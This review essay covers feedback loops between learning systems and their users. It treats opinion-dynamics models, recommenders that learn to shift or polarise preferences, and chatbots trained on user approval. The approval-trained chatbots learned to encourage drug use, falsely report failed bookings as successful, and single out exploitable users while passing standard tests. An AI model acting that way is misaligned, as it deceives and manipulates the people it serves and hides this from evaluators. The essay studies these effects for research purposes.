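$$\text{new opinion} = (1-a)\times\text{starting opinion} + a\times\text{average of friends' current opinions}.$$

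The number $a$ is the person's peer susceptibility. Someone with $a=0$ ignores their friends' opinions, and someone with $a=1$ adopts the average of them. Anyone in between keeps giving some weight to their own starting opinion, so friends can talk indefinitely without agreeing.

Take two friends who start at 0 and 1, both with $a=0.5$. After one exchange they are both at 0.5. After the next they are at 0.25 and 0.75, then at 0.375 and 0.625, and they eventually settle at one third and two thirds. In general, their conversation multiplies the gap between their starting opinions by

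$$c=\frac{1-a}{1+a},$$

which is one third in this example.

### Adding a platform that learns

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, add a platform that predicts everyone's opinion. Each person also has an innate opinion, which never changes, and a platform susceptibility $p$ between 0 and 1. One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The platform predicts each person's opinion and recommends content accordingly.
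2. This moves the person's starting opinion towards the prediction, to $(1-p)\times\text{innate opinion}+p\times\text{prediction}$.
3. Friends influence one another as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, for a fixed number of exchanges.
4. The platform observes the opinions people now express, retrains on them and makes new predictions.

Wu and colleagues mostly study perfect prediction, where the platform predicts exactly what each person last expressed. Showing people only their own views can still affect their opinions, because those views already include some influence from friends, and the platform carries that influence into the next round.

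Suppose the two friends have innate opinions of 0 and 1 and talk until their opinions settle. If the gap between them was $g$ in the last round, the platform's predictions also differ by $g$, and the next gap is

$$c\,(1-p+p\,g).$$

With $a=0.5$ and $p=0.5$, the gap is 0.333 in the first round, then 0.222, 0.204 and 0.201. It approaches 0.20, which follows from the general formula for the final gap,

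$$\frac{c(1-p)}{1-cp}.$$

With $p=0.9$ the final gap is only 0.05. At that point the predictions are performatively stable, so no one could tell from the platform's data that the friends would have stayed 0.33 apart without the platform.

But if the friends ignore each other, $a=0$ and $c=1$, so the gap stays at 1 for every $p$ below 1. Perfect prediction therefore amplifies peer influence but does not create agreement by itself.

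The size of the amplification has a simple form. The platform has the same effect on final opinions as raising everyone's peer susceptibility from $a$ to

$$\frac{a}{1-p(1-a)}.$$

For $a=0.5$, this is 0.67 when $p=0.5$ and 0.91 when $p=0.9$. The equivalence holds in any connected network where everyone has the same two susceptibilities and friends talk until their opinions settle. In this case, Wu and colleagues' equilibrium is the classical equilibrium of a population that listens more to its friends, although they describe it as qualitatively different from the classical one, and the two populations could not be distinguished by surveying their final opinions.

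Wu and colleagues prove that the variance of opinions falls as platform susceptibility rises, if everyone has the same susceptibilities and the same number of friends. The average opinion does not change. They also prove that opinions approach complete consensus as everyone's platform susceptibility approaches 1, in any connected network where everybody listens to their friends at least a little. In this extreme case, people start each round from the platform's prediction rather than their innate opinions. When friends have little influence, plenty of disagreement remains even if platform susceptibility is high. With $a=0.05$ and $p=0.9$, the two friends end up 0.49 apart.

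### Influence between people who never meet

A real platform has to guess the opinions of people who reveal little. Wu and colleagues consider one that observes only part of the population and predicts the observed average for everyone else. Through these predictions, people can influence strangers. Suppose an unobserved woman ignores her friends completely and has an innate opinion of 0 and a platform susceptibility of 0.5. If the observed average is 0.6, her opinion ends up at 0.30. If other people's views raise that average to 0.7, her opinion moves to 0.35.

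Prediction errors of this kind can create agreement without any peer influence. If the platform predicts the average for both friends, the final gap is $c(1-p)$, which is smaller than under perfect prediction whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1. The table compares the two platforms.

| Platform susceptibility | Perfect prediction, $a=0.5$ | Average for both, $a=0.5$ | Perfect prediction, $a=0$ | Average for both, $a=0$ |
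|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.10 |

In this example, a less accurate platform therefore homogenises opinions more. Predicting the average brings the friends closer in the first round, whereas perfect prediction has no effect until the model is retrained. Real recommenders fall between these two cases because they know something about each person but fill the gaps with other people's records.

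Wu and colleagues tested less idealised predictors in a simulation based on the social network Pokec. They estimated the attitudes of 2,163 connected users to smoking from their profile text. The simulated platform had access to 80% of the opinions and predicted the rest with a linear regression, a small neural network or a plain average. With each method, the variance of opinions fell nearly to zero over 30 retrainings. In another test, though, opinions sometimes diverged under the neural network without a clear trend. Only the friendships and initial attitudes came from data. The team assumed that users were far more susceptible to the platform (about 0.9 on average) than to their peers (about 0.1).

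The same amplification applies when a platform deliberately misrepresents somebody. Suppose ten people are all friends with each other, with innate opinions of 0 and $a=0.5$. The platform always predicts 1 for Jane, whose platform susceptibility is 0.5, and predicts the others perfectly. Tom, another of the ten, ignores the platform, so only conversation can move his opinion. If the remaining eight ignore it too, Tom's opinion ends up at 0.026. If their platform susceptibility is 0.9, it ends up at 0.078, three times as far from his innate opinion, because the platform's accurate predictions for the eight carry Jane's influence on them into the next round.

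Tom is at 0.026 after the first round in both cases, so a trial that stopped there would miss two thirds of the eventual effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that standard experiments may underestimate a platform's influence for this reason. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a similar amplification without retraining. A language model with a fixed bias edits the messages people send one another, and its effect on their opinions grows as they continue the exchange.

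### When personalisation polarises

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reach a very different conclusion from similar equations. Their model has one reader and a news site. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and every article takes one of the two extreme positions. The reader's next opinion is a weighted average of a fixed prejudice, the current opinion and the latest article. The probability of a click is

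$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\text{opinion}\times\text{article's position},$$

so readers prefer articles on their own side. The site mostly shows the position that has had the higher click rate so far, and shows the other 5% of the time.

In the main example, the prejudice and the latest article have equal weight, so a reader's average opinion settles halfway between the prejudice and the average article. If a site shows +1 articles 95% of the time, its average article has a position of 0.90. A reader with a mild prejudice of 0.30 ends up at 0.60, twice as extreme as the prejudice. If the early clicks happen to favour the other side, the site may settle on −1 articles instead, and the same reader ends up at −0.30. Readers with no prejudice go to 0.45 or −0.45 with about equal probability, so a population of identical moderates would split in two.

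This happens because the articles are more extreme than the reader. If the site could show articles at exactly 0.30, the reader would stay at 0.30. The platform in Wu and colleagues' model does this under perfect prediction, since its content always matches the opinion a person last expressed.

Changing only this assumption reverses the result. Take two friends with innate opinions of 0.4 and 0.6, $a=0.2$ and $p=0.5$. They end up 0.13 apart without a platform and 0.10 apart with one that predicts perfectly. Now suppose the platform has only extreme content, so it rounds each prediction to 0 or 1. The friends' starting opinions become 0.2 and 0.8, and after talking they settle at 0.3 and 0.7, a gap of 0.40, which is double the innate gap.

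A wider choice of articles would not necessarily help in Rossi and colleagues' model. There, a reader at 0.30 has a 65% chance of clicking on an article at +1, but only a 54.5% chance of clicking on one at 0.30, so a site that maximises clicks would choose the extreme article even if it had the moderate one. If readers instead preferred articles close to their own opinion, the same site would choose the moderate one. The disagreement between the models thus depends partly on whether people with mild views are drawn more to content that matches their view or to a stronger version of it.

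*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) extends this model to many people who discuss several topics. Recommendations can take any position, and one that matches a person's current opinion does not shift it. But engagement is still measured by multiplying the opinion by the recommendation, so it is highest when both are extreme. The platform balances engagement against penalties for polarisation, for moving people from their original views and for strong recommendations. If these penalties are too small, the policy that scores best by the platform's own measure can let opinions grow without limit. Mariano and Frasca derive a condition that guarantees the penalties are large enough to prevent this.

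### Hiding the friends who disagree

Wu and colleagues keep conversations between friends fixed, but a personalised feed can also reduce how much people hear from their friends by hiding opposing posts. In the two-person example, a feed that hid each friend's posts from the other would reduce $a$ to 0, and the gap would return to 1.

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) simulates this kind of filter with 100,000 people, who each hold opinion A or B. When someone logs in, they post their opinion and see up to 20 posts from friends. They then adopt A with a probability equal to the share of those posts that favour A. One feed is personalised and puts posts that agree with the user first. The others choose posts at random, newest first or oldest first. No model is retrained, but there is still a loop, because people's opinions affect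 which posts they see and those posts affect their opinions.

When the population starts evenly split between A and B, the overall shares stay even under every feed. When only 20% start with A, the personalised feed cuts that share to between 6% and 9%, while the other feeds leave it at about 20%. The personalised feed applies the same filter to both groups, but supporters of B usually have enough agreeing friends to fill the feed, so they rarely see A. Supporters of A often run out of agreeing posts and see B in the remaining places.

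In networks where people's friends tend to know each other, strong clusters of like-minded friends form even without a personalised feed, though personalisation generally strengthens them. These clusters help minority opinions survive. A population can therefore become more uniform overall while its friendship groups become more separate, so whether it has "polarised" depends on how polarisation is measured.

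In a further test, the platform replaced 10% of the posts in everyone's feed with posts for A. Support for A rose from 20% to a majority within 150 steps, and almost everyone supported it by step 500. This happens because nobody in the model has an innate opinion. If 20% of people hold A, a typical randomly selected feed with the added posts is 28% A, so support rises to match it, and the added posts then raise it again until no supporters of B are left. In Wu and colleagues' model, by contrast, innate opinions limit how far a small deviation can spread, as long as people keep some attachment to them.

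In *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), people both influence their contacts and replace them, and the balance between the two largely determines how the population evolves. In populations that eventually reach consensus, recommendations based on opinion tend to prevent a temporary period of high polarisation.

People's opinions can also change a great deal while their overall distribution stays the same. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, give an example where the initial opinions and the recommendations have the same bell-shaped distribution. Each person repeatedly receives the same randomly chosen recommendation. If people have almost no attachment to their original opinions, everyone ends up close to their recommendation, but the overall distribution looks the same as before. Researchers would have to follow the same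 individuals to detect this, because a survey that asked different people each time would find no change.

### Chatbots that learn from their users

Language models can create a similar loop because developers train them on what people write and prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that chatbots repeat users' beliefs back to them, users become more confident in those beliefs, and the next model learns from these more confident users. The population may eventually settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly change, which they call lock-in.

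In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements, tells the AI their current estimate and receives its combined estimate in return. The mistake is that people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence and $\lambda_2$ the weight people give to the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Beliefs fail to converge to the truth if

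$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on each trip from the people to the AI and back. When it exceeds 1, this recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so the errors in the earliest measurements become permanent.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But this assumes that the AI adds up everybody's confidence, and they acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI averages instead, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2>1$, however many users there are. People would then have to trust the AI more than its stated confidence warrants. Under the theorem, any departure from the exact truth also counts as false, however small, so an estimate that pools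 the early measurements of 100 people could be wrong forever but only slightly.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert that summarised everyone's views and reported them back. Opinions on all four topics started spread out and converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because simulated people may converge for reasons that don't apply to real ones. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the variance in opinions among language models playing people fell by between 36% and 51% over ten rounds, depending on the model, even when they had nobody to talk to. The lock-in simulation also gave its participants no new evidence about the topics, so it could not test whether such evidence would change their beliefs.

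Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. They then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of a model. By their main measure, it turned downwards at all three switches they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six results were in the direction of lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

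A new version may differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, so a change that appears when the versions switch does not show that the loop caused it. Diversity of concepts is also an indirect measure of agreement, because two people who both ask about abortion add little to it even if they hold opposite views. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and call for randomised experiments.

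A chatbot can also give users information they lack. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12.5 points compared with a control group, and a single tailored message reduced it by about 10 points. The lock-in model leaves out this kind of correction, and Qiu and colleagues say it is an open question how such forces interact with the loop.

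Personalised chatbots may drive opinions apart, whereas a shared chatbot may bring them together. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a finding that prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. It also warns that chatbots fitted to each user could confirm what that user already believes. An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found some evidence of both effects. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with the user, widened the confidence gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about 12 percentage points. An ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 5 to 7 points, though the lower estimate was not statistically significant.

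## Does a system gain by changing its users?

A recommender can change people even if nothing in its training rewards the change. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the oracle recommender only showed a person's current favourites, and the person's tastes drifted as a side effect. Training can also reward the change itself, because a system can get more reward by making its users easier to predict or satisfy. A system that does this has learned to steer its users, and better training may make it steer them further.

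Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 30% of chess videos. Each chess video they see raises their chance of clicking on the next one by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. If the recommender is trained to maximise only the next click, cooking is always the better choice, and ten cooking videos get 5 clicks on average. Ten chess videos would get 6.9. Their total is lower at first, equal after five videos and higher after that, because the viewer has become more likely to click on chess than on cooking.

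A recommender scored on the next response has no reason to accept that early loss, since its training never credits today's recommendation with tomorrow's clicks. Reinforcement learning can give it one. These methods train a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions, usually by maximising

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma=0$ only the next click matters. In the chess example, changing the viewer pays off in the long run if $\gamma$ is above about 0.69. The calculation would be the same for gambling videos, because it takes no account of whether the viewer is glad of the new interest.

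### How a training procedure can hide the incentive

Scoring a system only on its next response does not always stop it from learning to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this protection can fail when engineers change the training procedure but leave the scoring unchanged. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes, such as a change in who visits a news site or what they like. A system has an incentive to cause such a change whenever the change would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the training procedure would not lead the system to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited data, and revealed if it would.

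In one of two small tests, a system predicts two random numbers that each average 0, and training penalises squared error. The intended answer is 0 for both. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the number that affects the other, and 0 for the other, reduces this to about 1.25.

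In the other test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperation stands for investing in a changed environment. Defecting adds half a point now but subtracts a full point in the next round, so an agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that always defects loses half a point per round. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, which makes defection the intended behaviour.

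Systems given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The team then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often failed. Each copy still learned only from the present round, but a copy that happened to cooperate improved its own results in the next round, so it scored well at the next comparison and the procedure duplicated it.

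Even without such selection, an algorithm can fail. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. With $\gamma=0$, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The algorithm usually repeats its last action, so its estimate for cooperating comes largely from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards are higher. Cooperating can then appear to earn about as much as defecting.

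Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing people an article raises their interest in its topic, and readers who like the top article return more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. When the team compared recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. The simulation assumes that recommendations change readers' interests, so the experiment is evidence about the training method, not about how much real readers' interests change.

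The proposed fix, context swapping, rotates the copies among parallel environments, so that any benefit from changing an environment goes to the next copy that enters it. On a platform, this would mean giving each model new users before it could benefit from changing the old ones. Swapping brought the results of both tests back to near-normal levels, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some small populations. The method did not work well on the simulated news site.

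Companies may recreate the problem when they choose between models. A company might give several models separate groups of users for three months, then keep the model whose users watch most at the end. This favours any model that has turned its users into heavier viewers, even if every model learned only from the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, but the selection works in the same way.

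### Polarising readers before pleasing them

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that are meant to plan ahead. They define user tampering by comparison with a world where recommendations cannot affect preferences. A recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in that world. This definition distinguishes an incentive to change users from change that is only a side effect. A recommender that always showed each user's current favourite would not be exploiting tampering, however much it changed people, because it would follow the same rule in both worlds.

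In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning recommender shows a reader 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side make partisan readers more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

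The trained recommender showed left-wing readers mostly left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles for a quarter of the session and left-wing ones for the second half. Right-wing readers got the reverse. The recommender had no way to polarise the centrist, who got articles that matched their initial preferences.

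The strategy can increase total clicks because the early loss is small and the later gain is larger. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing reader. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the 75% limit, they would get only 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 articles would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

A much simpler policy earned about as much reward in the simulation as the trained one. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training still led to tampering when safer policies offered similar rewards. However, about a third of the random articles came from the opposing side, so the simple policy also polarised readers. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how much tampering increases the reward.

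One possible fix is to score every recommendation against a model of what the reader liked at the start, so that the system gains nothing by changing the reader. But if a reader later became interested in politics for reasons of their own, the system would keep making outdated recommendations.

### Who decides which changes are safe?

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to allow for some change. They propose that before deploying a new recommender, designers forecast how it would change people. The designer trains a model to estimate each person's next preferences from logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what people chose. The new recommender then offers a simulated person a list, the model simulates a choice, and that choice is added to the person's history before the next list. Because logs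 record choices and not preferences, the designer also has to assume a rule that connects the two.

The designer compares the forecast with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designer trusts to be fairly harmless. Carroll and colleagues suggest two baselines: the person's initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They call the second kind "natural" shifts. If $x_t$ is the item the person chooses at step $t$ and $u_t$ their current preferences, the recommender's reward at that step becomes

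$$u_t^\top x_t + \nu_1\,u_0^\top x_t + \nu_2\,(u_t^{\text{rnd}})^\top x_t,$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights that the designer chooses. An item now earns a high reward only if it would also have appealed to the person without the recommender's influence.

The team tested this on simulated users, whose choices were more predictable under some preferences than others. A system trained with reinforcement learning could therefore gain by shifting users towards the more predictable preferences. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by each set of preferences.

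| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the unpenalised reinforcement learner liked the items it recommended, but those items would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The recommender trained on the next choice also changed users, but less. The penalty largely prevented the change but reduced current engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

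In these runs the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When the team trained them on a model learned from logs instead, the penalty still worked, but the forecasts overrated the unpenalised recommender, predicting a total of 7.17 across the three measures when the true total was 3.36. The forecasts still correctly ranked it as the worse recommender.

The designer decides which shifts count as "safe", and that is a value judgement. If initial preferences are the standard, a beginner's growing taste for difficult novels counts against the recommender. If the standard is the preferences people would develop from random recommendations, it depends on the catalogue. On a site where most uploads are celebrity gossip, "natural" preferences would be those people develop from seeing mostly gossip. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and will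 penalise some harmless recommenders. They combine several measures to hedge against choosing the wrong one.

Krueger and colleagues would rather remove a system's incentive to change its users than give it an incentive to keep them as they are. An incentive to preserve preferences might lead the system to obstruct changes that come from good arguments. Their approach avoids having to decide which changes are good, but it doesn't prevent side effects, including the drift in the first row of the table. Anyone who wants to limit that drift has to decide which changes are harmful.

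### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can receive approval as soon as it answers, so it can gain from flattery without planning ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model after each round of conversations with simulated users, towards answers the users had rated thumbs-up and away from those they had rated thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs to do so and telling others that failed travel bookings had succeeded.

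The harm could be narrowly targeted. In the therapy conversations, the team made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration because they contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

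Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The team also used another language model to discard harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began talking people out of their trips instead.

This chatbot mostly exploited people as they already were. A user who wants encouragement to drink gives a thumbs-up for it without having changed. The clearest exception was a setting where users were undecided about a harmful action such as smoking. The chatbot played down the risks, more users went ahead, and those who did enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. They also rewarded the chatbot over up to ten exchanges and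 saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but training was unstable at that length.

Meta has tried something similar with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, or "Love" reaction. They used its predictions as one reward alongside helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions on at least a million live prompts each. The version with the greatest weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, roughly 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more Love reactions, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

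The chatbots became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This is good evidence that approval training on a live product can teach a model shortcuts. But this shortcut relied on when people leave hearts and did not depend on changing anyone's beliefs or tastes.

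People also reward flattery less consistently than the simulations assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, visitors to a public chatbot-ranking site favoured agreement by 23 percentage points, while annotators recruited to represent diverse values slightly favoured disagreement.

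Automated judges can introduce the incentive by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The team then trained a small model under rules that emphasised each of 20 such values, and under rules that emphasised the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rules emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Randomly picked values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

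### Assistants that remember their users

Many assistants now keep notes about a user and add them to later conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of such systems, distinguishes three ways they can defer too much to the user. An assistant may accept a user's false statement, confirm a memory it has no record of, or always take the user's side in moral and social disputes.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students take their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks. Each student sent 90 queries on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time.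 A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised this by an estimated 45 percentage points, but the conversations themselves raised it by only 12. The increases were 33 and 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and 16 and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Some of the effect has nothing to do with the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic when given unrelated artificial conversations.

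Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, also found that condensed memories were worse than full transcripts. They generated conversations in which a user voices a mistaken belief, then later asked the model a related question. They measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly without context but got wrong, in the user's favour, with it. On moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% with the whole conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. With two other memory systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medicine, no system raised the rate above 4%.

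Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. Such short notes tend to keep what the user believed and lose the assistant's objections. In a wider test, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Notes of a user's correct belief also influenced the models, leading them to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions they had first answered wrongly. Memory therefore made the models follow the user's recorded opinion, whether it was right or wrong.

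In the largest comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 questions written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Someone else's profile had little effect. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

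In these tests no model gained anything by agreeing, because none was learning from the answers. The extra agreement is a side effect of how the assistant stores and presents information. It could still contribute to a one-person version of the lock-in loop, in which the user's belief returns through the assistant's memory rather than retraining. The three studies measured the assistant's part of this loop, but not whether people became more confident.

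### Evidence from systems in use

In most of these experiments, the designers decided how users would change. Krueger and colleagues made interest grow with exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing articles polarise users, and Williams and colleagues made some users reward bad advice. The size of the effects is therefore almost useless as a forecast, but the experiments are better evidence about the effects of training. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training without changing the simulated readers' rules, the readers drifted further, so the training procedure caused the difference.

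Platforms use reinforcement learning on live audiences. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns directly from users' responses. In a live trial, this training raised watch time by 0.61% and time in the app by 0.30%. These gains could come from better matching or from viewers becoming easier to keep watching, and watch time alone isn't enough to tell which. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

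In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe rating, for potential to distort beliefs, applied to fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The team mostly could not observe what users did next, but found some who had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted sending them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

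Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this suggests that the feedback in a real product contains an incentive. Whether training reveals it depends on what else the developer rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a model built to score answers during training and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for distortion.

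Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations where users had left feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not attribute the rise to any particular model. It could reflect changes in the models, in who leaves feedback, or in how much people trust AI.

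## Has the loop been measured on working platforms?

To observe one full turn of the loop on a real platform, researchers must show that the system changed what people saw, that people behaved differently as a result, and that the model recommended different things after retraining on that behaviour. Most field studies cover only the first two. The third is hard to show because retraining happens inside the company's software, and a feed can change for many other reasons, such as new uploads or the time of year.

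Weng and colleagues reran their simulation of diners without retraining the model. Researchers cannot do this on a live platform because it has only one population. The nearest equivalent would be a trial with four groups. The company would change the recommendations for half its users. Within each half, it would serve some people from a model that retrains on their responses and the rest from a frozen copy that does not. If the change had a larger or longer effect on people with the retrained model, the difference would measure the loop. An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform in 2022 came fairly close, although it had no groups with a frozen model. Other field studies measure parts of the loop with more certainty.

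### How much does a ranking change what people click?

A loop can only be strong if people's behaviour depends on what the model does. The formal definition of performative power puts a number on this dependence. Take $N$ searches, and let the outcome of a search be 1 if the person clicks on a given result and 0 otherwise. Write $z_0(q)$ for the outcome of search $q$ under the platform's current way of arranging content and $z_a(q)$ for its outcome under an alternative arrangement $a$. The platform's performative power is

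$$\text{power}=\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,\big|z_a(q)-z_0(q)\big| ,$$

which is the largest average change in outcomes that the platform could cause by switching to one of the alternatives. If people clicked on the same things in whatever order they appeared, a search engine's power over clicks would be zero.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power without the search engines' help. They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers used during their everyday searches on Google and Bing between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension randomly chose either the normal page or an altered one, for example with the first two results swapped. It made any changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the volunteer could see the page. The extension recorded the positions of clicks but not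 the search terms or the websites. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

Volunteers clicked Google's first result in 43% of cases when it stayed in first place and in 24% when the extension moved it to second. Moving it down one place reduced its clicks by 44%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. Google's power over clicks on its first result is at least 0.19, the difference between the two rates. It could be higher, because the team tested only mild changes that volunteers were unlikely to notice.

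The team chose these changes with a legal case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival price-comparison services down the results while displaying its own in an eye-catching box. On searches where Google normally displays a shopping box, the box alone reduced clicks on the first result by 23%. The box, advertisements and a drop of one place together reduced them by 66%. These searches made up only 3.2% of the total, so this estimate is less certain than the one for a simple swap.

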